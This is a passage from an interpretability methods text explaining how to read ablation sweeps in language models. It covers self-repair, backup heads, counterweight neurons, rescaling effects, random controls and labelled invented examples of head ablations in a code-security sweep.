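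A second test removed the three main heads but held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. The backups still made their normal contribution but could not respond to the removal, so the extra loss measures how much they had compensated.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Some later attention layers then contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier study had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during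 training, produced them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

Part of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer and lowered it less after the ablation. This part did not involve any component taking over for the ablated one. For example, suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

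Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. In some cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

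They also found that self-repair can occur without any later head or neuron changing its output. Before computing token scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor *S′* is smaller and the remaining contributions count for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

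Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. Researchers can measure how much rescaling restores by repeating the ablation with the scaling factor fixed at its original value.

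Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed one. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers set them to a series of values on a scale they call the dose:

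$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here *v* is the inserted value, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ is the neuron's activation on the counterpart minus its activation on the current statement. Inserting the neuron's own value gives a dose of 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the counterpart's value gives −1.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2. Zeroing therefore gives later layers stronger evidence of falsehood than the false statement would. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the evidence for the right answer.

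Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later components supported the right verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with dose, and 52, which the researchers call counterweights, supported the verdict more as the main neurons supported it less. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B-it opposed the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 once the researchers had pushed the main neurons far enough in the opposite direction. On this account, the counterweights always respond to the main neurons, and an ablation only reveals that response.

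The evidence covers one task and one answer position, and the researchers chose the 81 components because their outputs favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The lines also hold only within the main neurons' natural range. It is therefore too early to conclude that all self-repair works this way. The experiment does suggest that researchers can distinguish two kinds of compensation by removing a quarter, half and three-quarters of a part's output. A counterweight's contribution will change in proportion to the amount removed, while a backup that switches on only after a serious loss will produce a bend in the curve.

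### Cliffs, slopes and plateaus

An early cliff suggests that the behaviour depends on a few parts, but the model may need those parts for almost everything it does. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deleted a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to continue repeated sequences in six models. Wang found the subspace by pooling the connections of all the heads, so other behaviours may depend on it too. Measuring the effect on unrelated tasks would show whether the damage is specific to the behaviour. If the cliff appears with zero ablation but not with mean ablation, the parts may mainly supply a constant that later layers depend on.

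A steady decline can come from many parts that each contribute a little, or from general damage that builds up with each removal. Removing random sets of the same size helps distinguish the two. When Jiang erased 32 directions that probes had found in a small transformer that tracked bracket depth, the model lost 83% of its performance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%. The loss from erasing the probe directions rose only slightly, but the gap between it and the control shrank by more than half.

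A smooth decline may also be an average of many sudden drops. If every prompt depends on a different head, performance on each prompt will drop suddenly when its head is ablated, while the average falls gradually. Plotting the prompts individually would show the separate drops.

A plateau can mean that the remaining behaviour depends on parts that the ranking missed. Ranking the remaining parts again after removing the first group may find them. The plateau may instead be the lowest value the measure can reach. For example, if Semgrep had the same false-alarm rate as in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, the measured vulnerability rate could level off at about 32% even if every program were safe. Reviewing some flagged programs by hand would reveal this.

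When performance holds up for a while and then collapses, the removals may have exhausted the backups, or the ranking may have placed the most important part too late. A researcher can check by removing only the part at which the curve dropped. If performance still collapses, the ranking was wrong. If the part matters only after the earlier ones are gone, it was probably a backup.

A threshold can produce the same delayed cliff without any redundancy. Suppose a model prefers the placeholder by 1.0 to 1.2 logits on every prompt, and each removed head lowers that margin by 0.1. A graph of the margin would be a straight line, but the first nine removals change no choices, and after 13 the model has changed its choice on every prompt.

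Limits on output length can also create or hide a collapse. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) found that a training method seemed to raise a model's maths score by 7.3 points on a test that counted unfinished answers as empty. With enough tokens for complete answers, the same model scored 3.5 points below the comparison. If an ablation makes programs longer, many may reach the limit at about the same set size, so a study should report how many outputs were cut off.

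### A rise and fall in true/false answers

*Decodability is Not Causality*, published by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues in September 2026, reports a sweep whose effect rose and then fell. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct read factual statements about subjects such as cities, translations and inventors, and answered true or false under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The task did not involve judging or writing code.

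The researchers started from a probe direction at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" logits responded to a small change in the feature.

Shared features ranked near the top for both the probe and the model's answer. Taking the top 32 to 1,024 features from each ranking gave shared sets of 5 to 126 features. Probe-only features ranked high for the probe but not for the model's answer, and the random set came from the remaining features. Both comparison sets were the same size as the shared set. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of probe-only features changed 6%, and removing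 the same number of random features changed 1%.

As a coherence check, Tiwari and colleagues measured how often the model still answered "True" or "False", and it always did. This rules out answers in some other form, but a model that said "False" every time would also pass.

The random control was a weak comparison because most of the randomly chosen features were probably inactive. A better comparison used the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe. Removing them took away 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but changed only about half as many answers. The effect therefore depended on which features the researchers removed, not only on how much of the residual stream's length they took away. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only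 features changed 8.5%.

When the researchers removed the shared features cumulatively, the effect peaked near 96 features.

| Shared features removed | Answers changed | Average "True" minus "False" logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.28 |
| 96 | 31% | 0.10 |
| 126 | 10% | 1.87 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the fall to features with opposing effects. When they ranked features for the model's answer, they used the size of each response and ignored its sign, so the ranking mixed features that favour "True" with features that favour "False". Removing the first 96 pushed the answers towards "False" overall, and removing the last 30 then pushed them back towards "True", so many of the changed answers reverted.

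At 96 features, the signed average of the gap between the two logits came close to zero because clear preferences for "True" on some statements cancelled those for "False" on others. The absolute gap averaged at least 1.7 throughout the sweep, so the model had not become indecisive.

The last 30 features may have had this effect only because the first 96 were already missing. Removing only those 30 from the intact model would test this. If the features' contributions are additive, the average should rise by about 1.8. Compensation could also have affected the whole curve, because the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues describe in Gemma-2-9B-it is in layer 38, well after the layer where Tiwari and colleagues intervened.

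Opposing effects can also make a larger removal less damaging in GPT-2 small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the model's name-completion circuit lowered the right name's lead by about 4.7 logits, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Some heads outside the circuit were probably still favouring the wrong name when only the circuit was replaced. Replacing every head presumably left little preference for either name.

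Removing 16 shared features in Tiwari and colleagues' sweep made the model less accurate. In a test on 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that 74 of the 90 changes made a correct answer wrong and 16 made a wrong answer correct. The features pushed the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement was true, so removing them led to more "False" answers, including on true statements.

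The split of 86 to 4 also reflects the model's starting point, since it had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. The ablation changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a difference that is still clear but much smaller than 86 to 4. This pattern resembles the shift towards "safe" in the Lund study's ablations.

### An invented code-security sweep

Suppose researchers ask a model to write 200 programs that search a database, and count how many are vulnerable to SQL injection. Using separate prompts, they rank the attention heads by how much each one pushes the model toward joined strings rather than placeholders. They then replace the output of each top-ranked head with its mean. The control columns show averages over 20 random sets of heads from the same layers.

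| Heads removed | Vulnerable programs | Working programs | Vulnerable, random heads | Working, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 4 | 38% | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% | 40% | 69% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% | 38% | 66% |
| 32 | 22% | 48% | 31% | 50% |
| 64 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 15% |

The vulnerability rate falls at every step. From that rate alone, the researchers might conclude that many heads contribute to SQL injection and that removing 64 works best.

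The column for working programs rules out that recommendation, because only 12% of the programs work with 64 heads removed. Most of the apparent gain in security could therefore come from code that does nothing. Removing 8 heads lowers the vulnerability rate by 13 points and the share of working programs by only 1 point. Removing 16 lowers them by 16 and 4 points.

The random control then changes the shape of the result. Removing 64 random heads lowers the vulnerability rate by 28 points, nearly as much as the 32-point fall for the chosen heads. Subtracting the chosen heads' rate from the random heads' rate gives the part of the effect that depends on which heads the researchers removed:

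| Heads removed | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further reduction from the chosen heads, in points | 2 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

The steady decline has become a rise followed by a fall. The fall occurs because general damage eventually lowers the rate for both groups, which leaves less room for a difference between them. This shape therefore doesn't require any component to have an opposing effect.

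The last column shows that ablating random heads reduces correctness almost as much as ablating the chosen ones, so there is little sign that the chosen heads have a special role in making programs work.

The sweep still provides evidence that a group of about eight heads makes SQL injection more likely on these prompts. It cannot show that ablating 16 heads works better than ablating 8, because the two vulnerability rates differ by only 3 points and, with 200 prompts, each has a margin of error of about 6 points. It also does not explain why the rate levels off at about 25%. The remaining warnings could be false alarms, or other heads could be producing the remaining vulnerable queries.

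### Peaks in layer sweeps

A layer sweep makes each removal separately, so a peak marks the layer where removal does the most damage, but the model may store or compute the relevant information elsewhere.

The mismatch that Jiang found between the best probe layer and the most damaging ablation was even wider in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. For bracket depth, the best probe was at layer 22 and the most damaging ablation was at layer 9. A third measure, replacing the whole stream at a layer with the stream from another input, can give a different result again. At layer 22 of a Mamba model, this replacement moved the output 97.5% of the way to the other answer, although deleting the probe's direction for the parity task had almost no effect. That layer held nearly everything needed to determine the answer, even though no single direction was essential.

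Early layers can look important because all the later layers depend on their output. Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules at different depths and measured how much these changed the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The changes continued through every later layer, and the total change was largest for the earliest modules. An early peak may therefore reflect how much of the model the intervention disturbs. Ablating random directions of similar variance at each layer gives a baseline for this disturbance.

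The same study used two measures to identify which layers were responsible when typing errors made a model fail. The first was how much the errors changed a layer's activations, and the second was how often restoring that layer's normal activations corrected the answer. In the two models whose results passed a reliability check, the two measures were strongly negatively correlated, from −0.72 to −0.88. Neighbouring layers give such similar results that each correlation rests on an estimated three to five independent data points, so the evidence that the measures disagree is stronger than the evidence for how much.

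Late layers can also stand out because few layers remain to compensate for their loss. Researchers can test this by repeating the sweep while holding the outputs of all layers after the ablated one at their original values. If an early layer's effect then grows while a late layer's hardly changes, self-repair had hidden part of the early layer's contribution.

Neighbouring layers also oppose each other in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, reversals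 were especially common on numbers, brackets and line breaks, which are all common in code.

An invented example shows how this could move a peak. Layer 10 detects a risky function call and adds 4 to the evidence that the code is vulnerable. Layer 11 then detects a length check and subtracts 3.

| Intervention | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Total evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −3 | 1 | |
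| Remove layer 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Remove layer 11 | +4 | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| Remove layer 10, hold layer 11 fixed | 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 |

An ordinary sweep would peak at layer 11, although layer 10 detected the risky call. Holding layer 11 at its usual output while ablating layer 10 reveals layer 10's full contribution. But this creates an unnatural combination, because layer 11 still corrects for output that layer 10 no longer produces, so the intervention is best used alongside the ordinary sweep.

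### Axes, averages and the best point

The horizontal scale can change the apparent shape of a curve. In the opening table, the steady decline loses exactly 1.5 points per head, but the row seems to hold up at first and then collapse because the set sizes double from column to column. A graph that spaces 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 heads equally would look the same way, while one plotted against the actual number of heads would show a straight line.

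The order of removal can also affect the curve's shape. Researchers can rank heads by replacing each one in a normal run, or by restoring each one in a run on a different prompt. For the name-completion task in GPT-2 medium, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two rankings. Cumulative sweeps based on them could therefore have very different shapes for the same model and task.

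Normalising the vertical axis can make small effects look large. A fall in the vulnerability rate from 4% to 2% is a 50% reduction, but in a test of 100 programs the difference is two programs. Normalised results also depend on the reference chosen. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, and Tiwari and colleagues note that 16 shared features reproduced two-thirds of that effect. On the same scale, the 54-feature set reproduced about 149%, so it must have affected the answers in ways that removing the probe direction did not.

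An average can hide differences between groups. In a test with 70 statements in each of 12 categories, removing the 16 shared features changed 8% of answers overall, but 24% of those about translations from Spanish and none in two other categories. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model may have preferred its original answers in those two categories too strongly for a small ablation to change them. A graph of margins by category would show whether the features had any effect there.

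Averaging over CWEs can give a flat curve when an ablation makes one weakness rarer and another more common. A weakness with many more test prompts than the others can also determine the shape of a pooled curve.

Reporting only the best point hides the curve's shape, and which point is best can depend on the criterion. In the invented code-security sweep, the vulnerability rate is lowest at 64 heads, but the advantage over random heads is largest at 16. In Jiang's bracket experiment, erasing 100 directions did the most damage, but the comparison with random directions was far more convincing at 32. The 31% peak in Tiwari and colleagues' sweep is probably a slight overestimate because it is the highest of several measured values.
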